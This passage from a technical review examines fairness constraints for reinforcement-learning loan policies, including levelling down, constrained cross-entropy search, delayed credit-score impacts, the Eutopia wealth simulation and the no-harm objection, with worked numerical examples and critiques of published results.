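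Their explanation is that parity doesn't specify what the common rate should be, so the rate depends on what else the method maximises. A method that maximises accuracy changes the least certain decisions in both groups, because changing those reduces accuracy the least. A lender that maximises profit likewise changes its least valuable decisions.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard code samples from two popular fairness toolkits and found levelling down in both. One sample, which used German credit data, narrowed the gap between men and women partly by raising the women's figure and partly by lowering the men's. The two-type example is more extreme because the minority gains nothing, which is partly a result of having only two kinds of applicant. In the earlier example of the narrow and wide groups, where repayment probabilities varied smoothly, the lender moved both cutoffs.

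They also point out that researchers usually report only the gap, which hides levelling down. Wen and colleagues' test of the linear program has this problem. They rounded and capped α and β to make the number of states finite, and set the tolerance at 0.01. The gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01, while the lender's total reward fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. But they don't give the two approval rates, so readers can't tell whether the minority got more loans or the majority got fewer.

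To remedy this, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a *minimum rate constraint*, which sets a floor for every group. It is easy to add to the lender's program because a floor on a group's approval rate is also linear. With equal-sized groups and a floor of 80%, the lender earns 0.067, about 4% less than the 0.070 it earns by levelling down, and makes 60% more loans.

So under a rule that requires only equal access, a very small difference in profit determines a very large difference in lending. A floor is better if the aim is to get more people loans. That aim is less clearly right in lending than in cancer screening, Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example, because the additional borrowers here have a 30% chance of default.

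### A second year

Now suppose applicants return for a second year, with a discount factor of 0.9. A high-risk borrower who repays becomes low-risk, and everyone else's risk level stays the same.

The first loan to a high-risk applicant still loses 0.16. But with probability 0.7 the borrower repays and brings a profit of 0.14 the next year, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.088 today. The net loss is about 0.072, so a lender without a fairness constraint would still refuse the loan.

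The loan also provides more access than before. The borrower gets one loan now and, with probability 0.7, another next year, which makes 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.63 units of discounted access. This access costs the lender about 0.044 per unit, while refusing a low-risk applicant still costs 0.14 per unit in either year.

When the groups are the same size, the most profitable fair policy raises the minority's access instead of cutting the majority's. It lends to about 70% of high-risk minority applicants in the first year and lends again to those who repay. The minority's approval rate is 85% in the first year and 74% in the second, the majority's is 80% in both, and the discounted averages are equal. This policy costs the lender about 7% of its profit over the two years, compared with 23% for cutting the majority's access.

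Raising access is the cheaper choice for the lender at any discount factor above about 0.10, so this happens even if the lender gives the second year little weight. With a third year, the first loan to a high-risk applicant becomes slightly profitable, and the lender makes it even without a fairness constraint. The access gap then shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 6.

These results would also hold if the borrowers who repay were low-risk all along and the loan only revealed it. If the defaulters' repayment probability drops to about 0.12, the high-risk group's average stays at 0.70, as in the loan model, where lending doesn't make people more reliable on average. The lender refuses the defaulters in the second year either way, so its costs are the same.

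### Where the exact method runs out

The solution is reliable only if the transition probabilities used to compute it are accurate. If high-risk applicants actually repay with probability 0.60, the two-year policy above leaves a tolerable access gap of just under two percentage points, but each first loan to a high-risk applicant has a net cost of 0.204 instead of 0.072. The lender could then lose far more money than it had planned, even with access close to parity.

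The number of states is the other obstacle. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes linear programs for constrained MDPs as computationally challenging even for small problems, because they have so many constraints. The basic loan model is probably manageable. If the lender follows each applicant for 50 decisions, as Wen and colleagues do in their simulation, there are at most about 66,000 combinations of group, repayments, defaults and refusals, and each leads to only three others. Real credit files contain much more information. Ten more features with five levels each would multiply the number of states by nearly ten million.

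Deciding about applicants in batches makes the problem much larger. With ten applicants who each have one of 100 possible records, there are 10²⁰ combinations of records, and 1,024 possible sets of decisions for each combination. Wen and colleagues consider this growth inevitable if each decision may depend on every applicant's record. A lender that only wants to limit its total lending can avoid this growth if the limit applies on average over time, because such a limit is one more linear constraint on individual decisions.

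Methods for larger problems usually don't guarantee finding the best policy. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, updates one group's policy at a time and acknowledges that this may miss the optimum. In the one-year example with a 30% minority and a tolerance of 0.1, suppose such a procedure starts with the minority's approval rate at 50% and adjusts the majority's first. It lowers the majority's rate to 60%, the highest the tolerance allows. It then leaves the minority's rate unchanged, because additional minority loans would lose money and the gap is already within the tolerance. The resulting profit is 0.080 per applicant. Approving 80% of the majority and 70% of the minority would satisfy the same constraint and earn 0.090.

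## Searching for a fair policy, and what the original simulation found

The linear program needs a finite list of states, but the loan model has infinitely many because α and β can grow without limit. Rounding and capping the two numbers makes the list finite but changes the model. For example, if the lender rounds β to the nearest whole number after every decision, the 0.1 added by a refusal is lost, so refusals no longer do any harm. A finer grid avoids this but has more states. Following each applicant for only a fixed number of years would also make the list finite, unless the credit file had continuous features.

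Wen and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that doesn't list states. It tries out policies on simulated applicants and gradually concentrates on the better policies. It can handle continuous records, and even people who change group, but it may not find the most profitable fair policy.

### The constrained cross-entropy method

The search needs policies that a few numbers can describe. A policy might, for instance, set the probability of approval by a formula with adjustable weights on α, β and the applicant's group. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over these weights, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve), and repeats four steps:

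1. Draw a fixed number of policies from the distribution.
2. Simulate applicants under each policy, and estimate the lender's reward and the access gap.
3. Rank the policies by access gap. If too few of them meet the tolerance, keep the ones with the smallest gaps. If enough do, rank those by the lender's reward and keep the best.
4. Refit the distribution to the policies it has kept, with more weight on those that earn more, and blend the result with the old distribution so that it doesn't move too far at once.

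To refit a Gaussian, the method takes the weighted mean and spread of the kept policies. It is named after cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution fits another, which the refitting step minimises.

The earlier one-year example with a 30% minority shows one round. There, a policy is just a pair of approval rates, and the lender approves low-risk applicants first. Suppose the algorithm draws five policies, keeps two, and accepts gaps of up to 0.08:

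| Majority approved | Minority approved | Access gap | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.083 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.077 |

Three policies meet the limit, so the algorithm keeps the two most profitable of them, in the second and fourth rows. The centre of the distribution moves towards approval rates of about 75% and 70%, and the next round draws policies from around those rates. If only one policy had met the limit, the algorithm would have kept the two with the smallest gaps, regardless of profit.

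Wen and Topcu (2018) introduced the method in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the constraint is a limit on an expected cost. Their simulations show that the search can start from policies that break the constraint and still find ones that satisfy it. This matters less in lending, because the search can start from a policy that approves everyone with the same probability, which is always fair. They also give conditions under which the search converges, though possibly to a local optimum.

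The weighting in the fourth step works only if the rewards are positive, which matters for interpreting the simulation results. Suppose the two kept policies lose 0.01 and 0.04. Each policy's weight is its share of the total, so the smaller loss gets 20% and the larger one 80%, and the search moves towards the worse policy. Many policies in the loan model lose money. Adding the same constant to every policy's reward solves this without changing their ranking.

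### The safety margin

The algorithm can only estimate the access gap, because it simulates a random sample of applicants for a limited number of years, while the fairness constraint covers all future years. To allow for both sources of error, Wen and colleagues tighten the limit from ε to (1 − σ)ε, where σ is between 0 and 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a policy passes only if its estimated gap is at most 0.05.

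After the last round, the algorithm draws one policy from the distribution and checks its gap against this tighter limit. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns nothing. The check is needed because the search selected policies with small estimated gaps, and some of those estimates were small by luck. The drawn policy therefore needs a new estimate, which that luck does not affect.

Wen and colleagues prove that, with enough simulated applicants and years, a policy that passes is actually within the tolerance with a probability that the lender can set in advance. Because an applicant's discounted average approval rate always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of applicants needed. For 95% confidence with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the lender needs about 14,000 in each group. With a discount factor of 0.9, each simulation should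 run for about 42 years. The formula in their theorem gives only eight, which is too few because the years after the eighth carry 43% of the weight, but the argument works if the simulations are long enough.

A smaller margin lets the lender use more of the tolerance but requires more simulation. With σ = 0.1, the lender can accept estimated gaps of up to 0.09 but must simulate about 350,000 applicants per group and 57 years. In the one-year example, the margin lowers profit only slightly, from 0.090 per applicant at the full tolerance of 0.1 to 0.089 at a gap of 0.08. The best policy at that smaller gap approves 80% of the majority and 72% of the minority.

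The guarantee covers only fairness, so the returned policy could earn far less than the best fair one. The search could also return no policy, even though refusing everyone would be fair. If the simulator misrepresents borrowers, the estimated gap would be wrong however many applicants the lender simulates.

### The simulated lender and its rivals

Wen and colleagues tested the search on the loan model, with 50 decisions for each applicant and a tolerance of 0.1. They used the same data as Hardt and colleagues on FICO scores, the most common credit scores in the United States, to set the minority's share of applicants and the two starting Beta distributions. They chose the risk penalty, the harm from a refusal and the numbers of opening loans by intuition. They say they wanted to understand what happens when a lender ignores feedback, not to study a real-world scenario.

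The Beta distributions simplify the score data, which Hardt and colleagues used directly. Both fitted curves peak at the two ends. About 21% of the simulated minority and 6% of the majority have less than a 10% chance of repaying, so a few opening loans are enough to identify many of the applicants least likely to repay.

The simulation compares the fair policy with three others. The first, *race-blind*, has no fairness constraint and doesn't use the group label. It is the most profitable policy possible, because two applicants with the same α and β have the same odds of every later sequence of repayments and defaults, regardless of group.

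The name is a little misleading, though, because a lender can infer the group from the record. Only repayments change α, and each adds exactly 1, so a majority applicant's α is always 0.653 plus a whole number and a minority applicant's is 0.488 plus a whole number. A rule that responded to the decimals could treat the two groups differently without using the label. A lender that uses a smooth formula is unlikely to do this by accident.

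The second rival ignores feedback. It requires equal approval rates among applicants as they first arrive and assumes that the population will stay the same. The two-year example from the previous section shows how this can fail. Suppose the lender approves 80% of each group in the first year. In the minority, that 80% consists of the 50% who are low-risk and another 30% who are high-risk. Three in ten of these high-risk borrowers default. The lender refuses the defaulters in the second year, so it approves only 71% of the minority but still approves 80% of the majority.

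The third rival must give both groups equal approval rates however the mix of records in each group changes. Everyone in the majority could have one record and everyone in the minority another, so the approval probability must be the same at those two records. The same argument applies to every pair of records, so the lender must ignore records and approve everyone with the same probability. At the listed parameters the average loan loses money, so the lender's best option under this constraint is to refuse everyone.

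This makes the third rival very weak. A lender that must guard against every conceivable population cannot use information about repayment. A milder safeguard would require parity each year among the people who actually apply, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* does.

### What the simulation found

Wen and colleagues ran the comparison once with demographic parity as the constraint and once with equal opportunity:

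| Policy | Lender's reward, demographic parity | Gap | Lender's reward, equal opportunity | Gap among the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignoring feedback | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Guarding against any change | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

The search met the tolerance in both cases. Under demographic parity, it cut the gap from 0.42 to 0.10 while the lender's reward fell by 0.03. Most of the original gap comes from differences in repayment, since a lender that knew every applicant's true repayment probability would still have a gap of about 0.33.

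Equal opportunity did not reduce the lender's profit, to two decimal places. This is plausible because the constraint counts only qualified applicants, and lending to them is usually profitable or close to it. Wen and colleagues note that Hardt and colleagues also found that equal opportunity cost less than demographic parity. But the parameters Wen and colleagues published don't include the repayment probability at which an applicant counts as qualified, and both the gap and the cost depend on it.

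The simulation was mainly meant to show that feedback matters, and the evidence is real but modest. The policy that ignores feedback exceeded the tolerance under both fairness definitions, but it still achieved 0.28 of the 0.32 reduction in the demographic parity gap and 0.26 of the 0.27 reduction under equal opportunity. Most of the improvement came from having any fairness constraint, and accounting for feedback added the rest.

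Wen and colleagues also ran the simulation with demographic parity at smaller tolerances. The policy that ignores feedback had a gap of 0.079 when the tolerance was 0.05, and a gap of 0.052, more than twice the limit, when it was 0.025. The constrained search stayed within both tolerances. As the tolerance falls from 0.1 to 0.025, the excess shrinks only from about 0.04 to 0.03, so it grows relative to the limit.

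These runs also suggest a simpler way for a lender to keep the gap to at most 0.1. It could leave feedback out of the constraint, aim for 0.05, and end up at 0.079. The two methods earned very similar rewards at every tolerance, so the lender would lose little. It would still need a simulation that includes feedback to choose that target.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the rewards are similar because many policies earn about the same, and the method that ignores feedback sometimes fails to pick a fair one. If so, the 0.01 difference between 10.41 and 10.40 is weak evidence of how much reward the lender gives up by accounting for feedback. Both the search and the simulated applicants involve chance, and the text gives no margin of error.

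The size of the feedback effect also depends on τ, the harm from a refusal. Wen and colleagues report runs with other tolerances but not with other values of τ. A larger τ would make the population change faster, and could make ignoring feedback much more or much less serious, depending on whom the lender refuses.

The linear program and the search ran on different versions of the loan model, so their results don't show how close the search came to the best fair policy. The results for the search, like those for the linear program, also omit the two groups' approval rates, so they don't rule out levelling down.

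### Rewards that are too large for the model

The rewards in the table are too high for the parameters that Wen and colleagues list. A loan of 1 earns at most 0.173 a year. A lender that approved everyone for 50 years and had no defaults would earn about 8.7 in total, and less after discounting. Every reward in the table is higher than 8.7. The published version of the paper lists the same parameters as the first version, so the mismatch remains. It also defines the lender's reward as an average per period, which could never exceed 0.173.

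A realistic ceiling is much lower than 8.7. A lender that knew every applicant's true repayment probability and lent only to those above the break-even cutoff would earn about 0.068 per applicant per year, or about 3.4 over 50 years without discounting. That is a third of what the race-blind policy supposedly earned.

A different unit of money would not explain this. The policy that guards against any change should refuse everyone and earn zero, whatever the unit, but its reported reward is 10.00. If the average applicant were profitable, as Wen and colleagues intended, this policy would approve everyone, but then careful selection of borrowers should be worth much more than the table shows. The interest rate would have to be roughly 400% for a fully informed lender to earn only about 4% more than one that approves everyone.

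A likely explanation is that the reported rewards include an added constant of 10. Without it, refusing everyone would earn 0, as expected, and the race-blind policy would earn 0.43. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fully informed lender would earn a total of about 0.68, so 0.43 is believable for a lender that has to learn from records. The linear program's rewards of 0.69 and 0.68, on a rounded version of the same model, are similar in size. The search requires positive rewards, which would be a good reason to add a constant. But Wen and colleagues don't mention one, so this is an inference.

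The explanation makes a large difference to the percentage costs:

| Cost compared with the race-blind policy | Rewards as reported | Rewards less 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, constrained cross-entropy | 0.3% | about 7% |
| Equal opportunity, constrained cross-entropy | less than 0.1% | at most about 2% |
| Guarding against any change | 4% | 100% |

The 7% is also uncertain because of rounding. A difference of 0.03 between two rounded rewards could be anything from 0.02 to 0.04, which puts the percentage between about 5% and 9%. The ranking of the policies and the access gaps don't depend on the constant. But 0.3% is not a reliable estimate of what equal access costs the lender in this model, because the same results are consistent with a cost more than twenty times as high.

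## What loans do to borrowers, and whether approval measures benefit

In the loan model, an applicant's individual reward is 1 whenever the lender offers a loan, even if the loan ends in default. But a default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have, so a lender could equalise approval rates by making loans that harm the group the fairness constraint is meant to protect. Whether this happens depends on how repayment, default and refusal each affect the applicant.

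### The borrower's cutoff and the lender's cutoff

The model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* follows a single lending decision and measures its effect by the borrower's credit score. Repayment adds *c*₊ points and default takes away *c*₋ points, so a borrower with repayment probability *p* can expect a change of

*p* *c*₊ − (1 − *p*) *c*₋.

This is zero when *p* = *c*₋/(*c*₊ + *c*₋). The lender's break-even cutoff has the same form, with its profit on a repaid loan replacing *c*₊ and its loss on a default replacing *c*₋.

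In the paper's tests on credit-score data, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, so the borrower's cutoff is 150/225, or two thirds. The lender loses either 4 or 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, which puts its cutoff at 0.80 or 0.91. (At the interest rate in Wen and colleagues' simulation the ratio is about 5.8, which gives the cutoff of 0.852.) With profit measured in units of the interest on one repaid loan, the expected results of a loan are:

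| Repayment probability | Change in borrower's score | Lender's profit, default costs 4 | Lender's profit, default costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +64 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | +41 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| 0.75 | +19 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| 0.60 | −15 | −1.00 | −3.40 |
| 0.30 | −83 | −2.50 | −6.70 |

Between the two cutoffs, a loan raises the borrower's expected score and loses the lender money. Below two thirds, it hurts both of them.

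A lender that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score as long as its cutoff is higher than the borrower's. The paper assumes the lender's cutoff is higher because a lender risks the whole principal to earn only the interest. That assumption is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on the 75 and 150 points, which are choices rather than estimates. If repayment added only 25 points instead of 75, the borrower's cutoff would be 0.857, and a lender with a cutoff of 0.80 would make some loans that lower expected scores even without a fairness constraint.

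### How parity can lower a group's average score

In an invented example, the majority makes up 82% of applicants. Of the majority, 80% repay with probability 0.95 and 20% with probability 0.30. Of the minority, 30% repay with probability 0.95, 20% with probability 0.75 and 50% with probability 0.30. The lender can tell the three types of applicant apart and loses 4 on each default.

Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves only applicants with a repayment probability of 0.95, who make up 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority. If it approves more of the minority, in order of repayment probability, the group's average score changes as follows (counting refused applicants as unchanged):

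| Minority approved | Change in minority's average score |
|---|---|
| 30% | +19.1 |
| 50% | +22.9 |
| 80% | −1.9 |
| 100% | −18.4 |

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* calls this relation the *outcome curve*. It rises until the lender reaches the borrower's cutoff, then falls. In the example, it crosses zero at an approval rate of about 78%.

Under exact parity, a lender that raises the common approval rate from 50% to 80% loses 2.50 on each additional minority borrower in order to keep majority borrowers who bring in 0.75 each. There are 82 majority applicants for every 18 minority applicants, so the higher rate is more profitable (82 × 0.75 = 61.5, against 18 × 2.50 = 45). The lender therefore approves 80% of each group, and the minority's average score falls by 1.9 points.

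If a default costs the lender 10, the same step would lose money, because each bad loan loses 6.70 and each good customer earns only 0.45. The lender approves 50% of both groups, and the minority's average score rises by 22.9 points, more than without the constraint. So parity does more damage when defaults cost the lender less. It also does more damage to small groups. With a default cost of 4, the lender would stop at 50% if the minority made up more than about 23% of applicants.

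The paper finds the same pattern in 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, where 18% of borrowers are Black and the rest are white. Parity lowers the average score of Black borrowers when a default costs the lender 4, but not when it costs 10. Equal opportunity doesn't lower it in either case. People are classed as defaulting if they fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, so the data show who gets into trouble with debt but don't measure how one more loan affects them.

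The paper proves that either constraint can be the more harmful one, depending on how scores are distributed. Equal opportunity can make the lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone, if the lender already approves a larger share of the applicants who would repay in that group than in the other. If the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, so a constraint that raises approvals is more likely to help.

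The distributions that Wen and colleagues fitted give a milder result than the invented example. A lender that knows every applicant's repayment probability and makes one decision maximizes profit under exact parity by approving about 45% of each group, instead of 59% of the majority and 26% of the minority. With the same score changes of 75 and 150 points, the minority's average score rises by about 19 points instead of 16, and the majority's by about 33 instead of 41. The minority's average would start to fall only if the lender approved more than about 73% of the group.

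In these distributions, equal access doesn't harm minority borrowers on average, but the majority loses more points than the minority gains. A lender that made every loan that raises the borrower's expected score, and no others, would not provide equal access either. It would approve 71% of the majority and 40% of the minority.

### What a refusal does

So far a refusal has had no effect on the applicant. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* acknowledges that a declined application can lower a credit score, but treats the effect as small next to that of a default. If a refusal costs *d* points, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal whenever

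*p* > (150 − *d*)/225.

In Wen and colleagues' model, ten refusals do as much harm as one default. On this scale, that makes *d*, the harm from a refusal, equal to 15 points and lowers the borrower's cutoff from 0.67 to 0.60. More loans then count as beneficial, but a loan to someone with a repayment probability of 0.30 still does them 83 points of harm on average, compared with 15 for a refusal.

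Wen and colleagues' own update rule gives more support to their choice of reward. Under this rule, only refusals lower the lender's estimate of an applicant on average, so approval looks better than refusal for the average applicant with any given record, however bad. Approval is therefore a sensible measure of benefit inside the model, but only on average across people with the same record. If the minority applicant who had repaid six of seven loans has a true repayment probability below about 0.72, a loan is expected to lower the lender's estimate of them more than a refusal would.

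The best case for a fairness constraint comes from loans between the borrower's cutoff of two thirds and the lender's cutoff of 0.852. These loans would help the borrowers, but a lender that looks only at profit from the next loan refuses them. About 14% of the simulated minority and 12% of the majority are in this range. Parity can lead the lender to approve these people, but it doesn't prevent the lender from also approving people below the borrower's cutoff.

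*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* suggests dropping parity and raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. In the invented example, with a default cost of 4, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Majority approved | Minority approved | Change in minority's average score | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
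| No constraint | 80% | 30% | +19.1 | 0.533 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −1.9 | 0.389 |
| Equal opportunity | 64% | 50% | +22.9 | 0.426 |
| Highest minority scores | 80% | 50% | +22.9 | 0.524 |

Aiming for the highest minority scores costs the lender less than 2% of its profit and doesn't take loans away from anyone. But it leaves an access gap of 30 percentage points, which someone who values equal access for its own sake would reject. It also requires the lender to know how loans affect scores. If a default actually lowers a score by 300 points instead of 150, a loan helps borrowers on average only when their repayment probability is above 0.80, so lending to people at 0.75 harms them.

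### Other ways to count a benefit

An individual reward doesn't have to be approval. It could be a repaid loan, a change in credit score or a change in wealth. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, use wealth. In their simulated economy, a borrower who repays ends up richer by 17% of the loan, after interest, and a borrower who defaults ends up no richer or poorer. For a borrower with a repayment probability of 0.60 and a loan of $30,000, the four measures give:

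| Individual reward | Expected value of the loan to the borrower |
|---|---|
| Approval | 1 |
| Repaid loan | 0.60 |
| Change in credit score | −15 points |
| Change in wealth | +$3,060 |

This loan is harmful only when measured by the change in score. It would also be harmful by the wealth measure if a default cost the borrower more than $7,650, about a quarter of the loan.

The choice of reward also affects how hard equality is to achieve. In Wen and colleagues' distributions, 58% of the majority would receive and repay a loan from a fully informed lender with no fairness constraint, but only 50% of the minority would repay even if the lender approved all of them. Exact equality in repaid loans would therefore require the lender to refuse majority applicants who are very likely to repay.

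Approval also has practical advantages as a measure of benefit. A lender can count approvals on the day it makes them, without a theory of how debt affects borrowers. It can also always equalise approvals across groups, which is not possible with every reward.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure benefit by the change in an applicant's qualification, which is a credit score in their lending test. A policy satisfies their condition, *qualification gain parity*, if the average total gain is the same in both groups. They split each group's gain into three parts to find out how much of any gap between the groups the lender's decisions cause.

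Suppose a borrower with no credit history gains 2 points in a year without a loan and 20 in a year with one. The loan also gives them an established record. People with established records gain 10 points in a year without a loan and 30 in a year with one. If the lender approves this borrower two years in a row, the borrower gains 20 points and then 30, for a total of 50.

- Without any loans, they would have gained 2 + 2 = 4 points. Lear and Zhang call this part *spurious*, because the policy has nothing to do with it.
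- Now let the loans change the borrower's record, but count each year's gain as if the lender had refused them that year. The total is 2 + 10 = 12 points. The extra 8 points are the *indirect* effect, which comes from reaching a better position.
- The remaining 38 points are the *direct* effect of receiving the loans.

A gap between groups in the spurious part would exist even if the lender refused everyone, whereas a gap in the direct part depends on whom the lender approves and how much those people gain from a loan.

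The condition is related to *benefit fairness*, a requirement from earlier work by Plecko and Bareinboim that people who would gain equally from a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. If gains depend only on repayment probability, a lender with one cutoff for everybody satisfies benefit fairness, however large the gap in access between groups. Benefit fairness makes the direct effects equal only if the two groups also have the same mix of people who gain a lot and who gain little.

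Lear and Zhang suggest defining the gain so that the benefit of a loan doesn't depend on the borrower's group, which would bring the two requirements closer together. That could be a fair correction if a point of credit score is worth more to one group than to the other. Otherwise it changes how the lender counts the gains without changing anything for borrowers.

Two versions of the method were tested in a simulated lending environment that many studies share, with repayment probabilities drawn from Home Credit and Lending Club loan data. One version penalises gaps in qualification gain, and the other also penalises departures from benefit fairness. Both left smaller gaps in qualification gain than three other learning methods, one of which aimed only for profit. The version with one penalty earned about as much as the other methods, but adding the benefit-fairness penalty tended to lower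 profit. Training reduced the direct effect's share of the gap much more than the indirect effect's. This makes sense because a lender controls approvals directly and can affect people's later circumstances only through those approvals.

### Equal decisions and equal wealth

Palit and colleagues built *Eutopia* to compare a lender that equalises its decisions with one that equalises wealth. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from US census data on income. The men start $13,200 richer on average. Default probabilities run from 5% to 25% within each group, so men and women are equally likely to repay on average. Loans average about $30,000 at 18% interest.

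The groups differ in how often they apply. People in the wealthier group apply more, and each approval encourages further applications from the same group. This means that a small initial advantage can grow. Palit and colleagues trained lenders for 1,000 rounds and then followed them for 3,000 more, with ten runs for each objective. Their main learning method takes into account that lending changes who applies later. It produced these results, where the average gains follow from the wealth gaps and growth ratios that they report:

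| Lender's objective | Profit, as share of the maximum it found | Final wealth gap | Women's average gain | Men's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | $1,181,000 | $320,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 99% | $1,087,000 | $360,000 | $1,430,000 |
| Profit and equal wealth, adjustable weight | 17% | $72,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weight | 65% | $47,000 | $740,000 | $770,000 |

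The dollar amounts are unrealistic because people in the simulation take out hundreds of loans, but the contrast between the objectives is clear. Equal opportunity hardly changes anything. The lender approves 65% of applications from each group, but men file 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. Men receive an average of 318 loans each and women 80. Between a fifth and a quarter of each group never get a loan.

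Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires equal outcomes instead of equal decisions. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because their equal-opportunity rule compares approvals per application, not per person. The two measures are the same in Wen and colleagues' model, where everyone applies every year. Under a rule that required equal numbers of loans per person, 318 against 80 would be a large access gap. Much of the damage in Eutopia therefore comes from leaving out people who have stopped applying, and a lender could address that without measuring anyone's wealth.

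Defaults also cost borrowers nothing in Eutopia. Every loan raises the borrower's expected wealth, even if they will almost certainly default, so the borrower's cutoff is zero. Parity therefore can't harm borrowers here as it does in the credit-score model. This helps explain why the lender with the adjustable weight looks so good for borrowers. It approves about three quarters of all applications, which costs it most of its profit but never hurts anybody it lends to. The comparison between equal decisions and equal wealth could differ in a simulation where defaults made people poorer.

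The two equal-wealth lenders differ in the weight they give to the wealth gap. One uses an adjustable weight, which rises while the gap is too large and falls once it is small enough. This weight swung between its highest and lowest values, and the lender earned little. The other uses a fixed weight of 1.87. It made fewer and safer loans, with almost identical approval rates for men and women, and Palit and colleagues present it as retaining two thirds of the maximum profit.

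They also argue that a lender needs a learning method that anticipates changes in who applies, but their own comparison weakens this argument. Soft actor-critic, a standard method that doesn't anticipate such changes, earned 70% of the maximum profit and ended with a gap of only $8,000 when it used the equal-wealth objective with adjustable weight. Both results are better than those of their preferred lender. They treated soft actor-critic only as a baseline because it settled on nearly the same cutoff under most objectives. The choice of objective mattered much more than the choice of method. Soft actor-critic ended with a gap of $1.5 million when its objective was equal opportunity.

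The small gaps are also less dependable than they appear in the table. The $72,000 is the gap between averages over ten runs, so runs in which women came out ahead offset runs in which men did. The average gap within a single run was $252,000. When Palit and colleagues doubled the effect of lending on wealth and on later applications, it rose to $1.2 million, with large differences between runs.

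A lender that refuses everyone in Eutopia keeps the wealth gap at its initial $13,200, smaller than either gap in the equal-wealth rows of the table. But it leaves women about $740,000 poorer than the fixed-weight lender would. A small gap alone therefore does not show that a policy benefits anyone.

### The no-harm objection

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, direct this objection at Wen and colleagues. A lender that maximises profit under an equality constraint is not penalised for making a group worse off, so it may meet the constraint by doing so. They call this a violation of the *no-harm principle*, which rules out lowering one group's qualifications without improving another's. Levelling down approval rates is the same problem, applied to access to loans instead of qualifications.

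In the invented example, requiring equal average gains hurts the majority much more than it helps the minority. Without the requirement, the majority's average score rises by 51 points and the minority's by 19.1. No policy can raise the minority's average by more than 22.9 points. The lender's most profitable way to meet the requirement is to lend to 50% of the minority and cut the majority's approval rate from 80% to 36%, so that both groups gain 22.9 points. The majority's gain is then 28 points smaller than it would be without the requirement, the minority's is less than 4 points larger, and the lender's profit falls by more than half.

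Blandin and Kash's solution is to replace the constraint with a weighted sum of three rewards:

λ_D × profit + λ_Q × (sum of the two groups' scores) − λ_F × (gap between the two groups' scores).

They write the last part as a reward for reducing the gap, which is equivalent over a whole run. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the result because it is a single reward.

The most useful case is λ_Q = λ_F. If the groups' scores are *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, and *Y*₀ is lower, then

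(*Y*₀ + *Y*₁) − (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = 2*Y*₀.

The better-off group's score cancels out, so the lender is maximising its profit plus a bonus for the score of whichever group is worse off. No policy can earn more than the profit-maximising one, so the lender will choose a different policy only if the lower of the two scores is at least as high as it would be under the profit-maximising policy. The disadvantaged group therefore can't end up worse off than under pure profit maximisation.

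While the minority is behind, this rule is almost the same as the one in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, except that it puts a weight on the minority's score instead of limiting lost profit. In the invented example, a suitable weight leads to the same policy of approving 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and the majority keeps its 51 points.

Other weights give weaker guarantees. If λ_Q is at least as large as λ_F, at least one group is no worse off. Neither group is worse off if λ_Q is no larger than λ_F and the two groups would have had equal scores under profit maximisation. If the lender's policy is only approximately optimal, the possible harm grows in proportion to the error.

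Even with equal weights, the better-off group has little protection. Its score isn't part of the objective while it is ahead, so the lender could accept a large loss for that group in exchange for a tiny gain for the other. The guarantee is also relative to what a profit-maximising lender would do, so if that lender would ruin a group's credit, a policy that does slightly less damage counts as harmless.

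Blandin and Kash tested their method on a very small problem with two lending decisions, one person from each group, and credit scores of 0, 1 or 2, which have repayment probabilities of 0.25, 0.67 and 0.75. Under three assumptions about how scores change, they compared it with a lender that must keep the two groups' average scores among initially qualified people within 0.05 of each other. That constraint lowered both groups' average scores in all three cases. Their method, with equal weight on profit, total scores and the gap, raised both groups' scores each time, with only a small loss of profit.

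These results show that an equality constraint on scores can harm everybody, but they don't test the constraint in Wen and colleagues' loan model, which equalises approvals. The simulated lender also gains one unit of cash from a repaid loan and loses one from a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.50 instead of 0.852. Under the basic rules, a borrower's score also rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default. The lender's and borrower's cutoffs are therefore the same, apart from limits on cash and scores, and hardly any loans help the borrower while costing the lender money. A test with realistic interest rates would show how much profit a lender has to give up to make such loans.

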